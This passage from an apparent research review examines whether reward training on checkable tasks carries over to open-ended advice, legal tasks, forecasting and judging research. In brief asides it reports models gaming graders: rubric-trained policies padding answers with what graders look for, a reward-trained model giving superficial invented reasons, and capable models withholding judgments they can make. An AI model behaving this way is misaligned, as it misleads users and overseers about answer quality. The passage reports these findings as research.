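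The open-ended scores are less reliable than the mathematics scores because they come from model judges. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the ranking stayed the same, but chat training's lead over mathematics training with answer checks fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The lead remained large after an adjustment for length and formatting, so longer responses explain little of it. But the reward model and the judges may share a bias toward certain kinds of response, and no humans compared the responses.

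The mathematics results don't depend on a judge, but random rewards might have produced some of the same gain. They greatly improved another Qwen model's score on the same benchmark, as described earlier, and none of the runs here tested them. Most of the mathematics gain from chat training also appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which suggests that training mainly drew out an ability the model already had. On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, increasing the number of chat prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the score from 34.8 to 61.2.

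### From following instructions to legal advice

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, tested whether a skill carries over to tasks more like advice. Their method starts from the difficulty of writing a precise rubric for a vague request:

1. Several strong models answer the request, and another model extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A model rewrites the request as a specific situation whose answer depends on one or two of those points. A question about safe testosterone levels in men, for example, became one about a powerlifter with a particular test result.
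3. A model compares a strong answer with the policy's answer and writes criteria for what the policy missed.
4. The researchers keep only the requests on which the policy already meets 20% to 50% of the criteria, so that the rewards vary enough to learn from.

The second step matters because models that narrowed a request without the key points tended to cite documents the policy could not access. In the testosterone example, the rewritten question was about the contents of a particular medical guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so they all received the same reward. With the key points, 10 of 13 criteria separated better answers from worse ones.

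Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 of these rewritten requests, then tested it on moral dilemmas, Chinese legal tasks and reasoning puzzles set in stories, none of which it had trained on.

| Training | Moral dilemmas | Legal tasks | Story puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Instructions a program can check | 52.3 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
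| Mathematics with answer checks and a length penalty | 48.7 | 54.0 | 65.5 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Rubrics for the rewritten requests (QUBRIC) | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

On the legal test, the score rose by 12.6 points for drafting documents, 10.7 for advising members of the public and 3.2 for analysing cases. The advice task resembles the job question because in both the user describes an unclear situation and the model has to identify the issues and ask for missing facts. Case analysis depends more on knowing the law, which the training did not teach.

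Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a more structured way of reasoning. The breakdown of the case-analysis scores doesn't fully support this, because marks for citing the right statutes rose as much as marks for reasoning (3.8 and 3.7 points).

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the moral and legal answers against written criteria. A policy trained on rubrics may have learned to include more of what graders look for, as happened in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. The legal gain also dropped from 8.9 points to 4.2 when the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading. The story puzzles have fixed answers, so the 4.2-point gain there is better evidence that a skill carried over, although it comes from a single training run.

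Mathematics training gave this model almost no benefit on average. Like Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it could already follow instructions, so both results suggest that mathematics training does little to improve a model's open-ended answers once the model can follow instructions.

The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. Training on instructions that a program can check, such as formatting rules, produced the best score on a test of such instructions (89.4, compared with 82.3 for QUBRIC). On the hard open-ended prompts in Arena-Hard, the same training lowered the score from 71.0 to 63.8, while QUBRIC raised it to 76.5.

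### Whether broader training will be enough

Perhaps these experiments used too few kinds of task. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for training on a broad range of tasks in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compared reward training today with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and its improvements there did not carry over well to other writing. GPT-2 was trained on pages from across the internet and began to do things it had not been trained to do, such as sensibly continuing a list of house sizes and prices.

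Amodei says reward training started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. With this breadth, he expects that developers will not need to teach every skill separately, just as they did not need to show GPT-2 every possible sentence.

Patel suggested that Amodei's emphasis on verifiable tasks implied some doubt about generalization. Amodei answered that there is already "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He remained unsure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel, where he thought models might improve but still fall short. He also counted subjective rewards, such as human preferences, as part of reward training, so he wasn't claiming that checking answers alone would be enough.

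Bowkis and colleagues accept that models do well on some fuzzy tasks, including writing, but doubt that training on tasks with checkable answers is the reason. They think a better explanation is that developers train models on similar fuzzy tasks, using human feedback or the models' own critiques. Such training would not work for safety evidence, because the feedback there, unlike feedback on writing, is systematically wrong.

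For ordinary conversation, the experiments by Yin and colleagues favour this explanation. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on about 230,000 web questions with answer checks. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Feedback on chat requests helped far more. However, General-Reasoner-4B is small and narrowly trained by the standards of leading developers. Larger models with broader training may behave differently, just as an experiment on GPT-1 would have been a misleading guide to what GPT-2 could do.

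*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) models training tasks mathematically as a sample from a larger family of proxies, each with its own examples, measure of error and acceptable level of error. It analyzes how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the rest. Any guarantee depends on how well the family represents the real goal and on assumptions about how the sampled proxies relate to the others. Adding a thousand tasks with answer keys would therefore help with career advice only if advice is related to those tasks in the way the assumptions require.

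A model that has the necessary skill may not use it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that 98% of them had not been studied before, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they could judge and what they reported. A test that asks an AI career adviser how likely an employer is to fail could therefore show good judgment that doesn't appear in the advice users receive.

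### Predicting research results that are already known

Research completed after a model's training data ends is a closer stand-in for the target task, because the model has to weigh incomplete evidence, as a reviewer of safety research does.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried a simple version. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. A model read the goal and a description of each method, with the results removed, and predicted which had scored higher. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right method in both orders of presentation.

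| Model | Language research | Other fields, papers from 2024 on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training, reasoning first | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B trained by reward, reasoning first | 71.4% | 49.1% |

The small trained models beat GPT-5 on language research, where most test pairs came from the same leaderboards as the training pairs. In other fields, they performed about as well as GPT-5.

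The score expected by chance depends on how a model guesses. A model that guesses afresh each time will be right in both orders 25% of the time, while a model that picks a method at random and sticks to it will score 50%. Training made the models much more consistent, which moves the chance score closer to 50%, so a score of 46% to 49% is weak evidence that they could judge research in a new field. They did better on 1,750 pairs that other researchers had assembled from various areas, where the reward-trained model in the table scored 67.5%.

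Rewarding correct predictions did not produce good reasoning. In one run, the model stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, it repeated the same few sentences. The reward-trained model in the table often gave superficial reasons, such as claiming that one method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. This matters for advice because someone deciding whether to resign has to compare the model's reasons with facts that only they know.

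Some of these papers may also have been in the models' training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier and so would include fewer of the results. They propose training such models on different proxies and measuring which proxy helps most on the completed research. This would directly test whether a skill carries over, to the extent that the completed problems resemble the open ones.

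A benchmark score is enough to determine which of two methods did better on that benchmark. Agreement among scientists is a less reliable reference. For example, most physicists in the late nineteenth century believed in the aether, an idea that physicists later abandoned.

### Forecasts and new experiments

News events provide many more known outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August.

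The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Part of its reward is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

score = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, its average score is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 scores 0.27. The Brier score therefore penalizes overconfidence, unlike the judges who rewarded confident prose. Chandak and colleagues combined it with a reward for accuracy, because rewarding accuracy alone made the probabilities less reliable, and using the Brier score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions.

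The trained model matched much larger commercial models of the time. Its probabilities also became more reliable on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, so at least one useful skill, judging how confident to be, carried over. That skill would help an adviser who is asked whether an employer will survive the year.

Many of the generated forecasting questions contained hints that gave away the answer, and training on them without removing the hints made the model worse at forecasting. Bad reasoning can also get a yes-or-no question right half the time by luck, so Chandak and colleagues used questions whose answers were names and places. Their filters kept only 7% of the candidate questions, all with short, definite answers that could be found in a news article.

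Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a harder part of safety review by having a model forecast sets of related events. Researchers could then measure whether the model accounts for what the events have in common, as a reviewer of the ten safety papers would have to.

Models can also learn to forecast other models' behavior, much as in Bowkis and colleagues' example of predicting the results of honesty tests. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a forecaster to predict, among other things, how consistently a model would repeat an answer. The forecaster still outperformed two leading models on a held-out part of one dataset without further training. For entirely new datasets, the researchers trained it on the new data for up to about 600 more steps. These tests measure transfer between prediction tasks and don't show whether the forecaster could design a good honesty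 test.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to that because it judges a model's choice of experiments by what they achieve. The model being tested proposes experiments on an AI research problem, a separate coding model runs them, and the first model uses the results to plan the next ones. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of eight problems. The best expert attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

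This is a stricter test than the one for Ye and Benton's research plans, which only needed a good rating from another model. But each attempt could take up to 40 hours on a powerful chip, which is too long when training has to compute the reward thousands of times. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick, easily checked results, so the test leaves out much of what makes safety research hard to judge.

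It also gives the model a fixed problem. *rTaste* (2026) has research agents propose small experiments based on a new paper, predict the results and choose which to run. An agent scored only on its predictions could propose experiments with obvious results, so the choice of experiment needs a separate score.

Forecasts and research questions are closer than debates on mathematics problems to the judgments people want from an adviser, because the evidence is incomplete and the model has to say how sure it is. However, a single outcome is weaker evidence of an answer's quality than an answer key, since sound forecasts of 80% will be wrong one time in five. Unlike stories, personalized replies and advice graded by a panel, forecasts and research questions have outcomes that don't depend on whether anyone liked the answer.

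The drawback is that the result does not reflect what any user wants. A model could correctly estimate that an employer has a 70% chance of surviving the year, but an employee would still have to decide whether that is high enough to stay.
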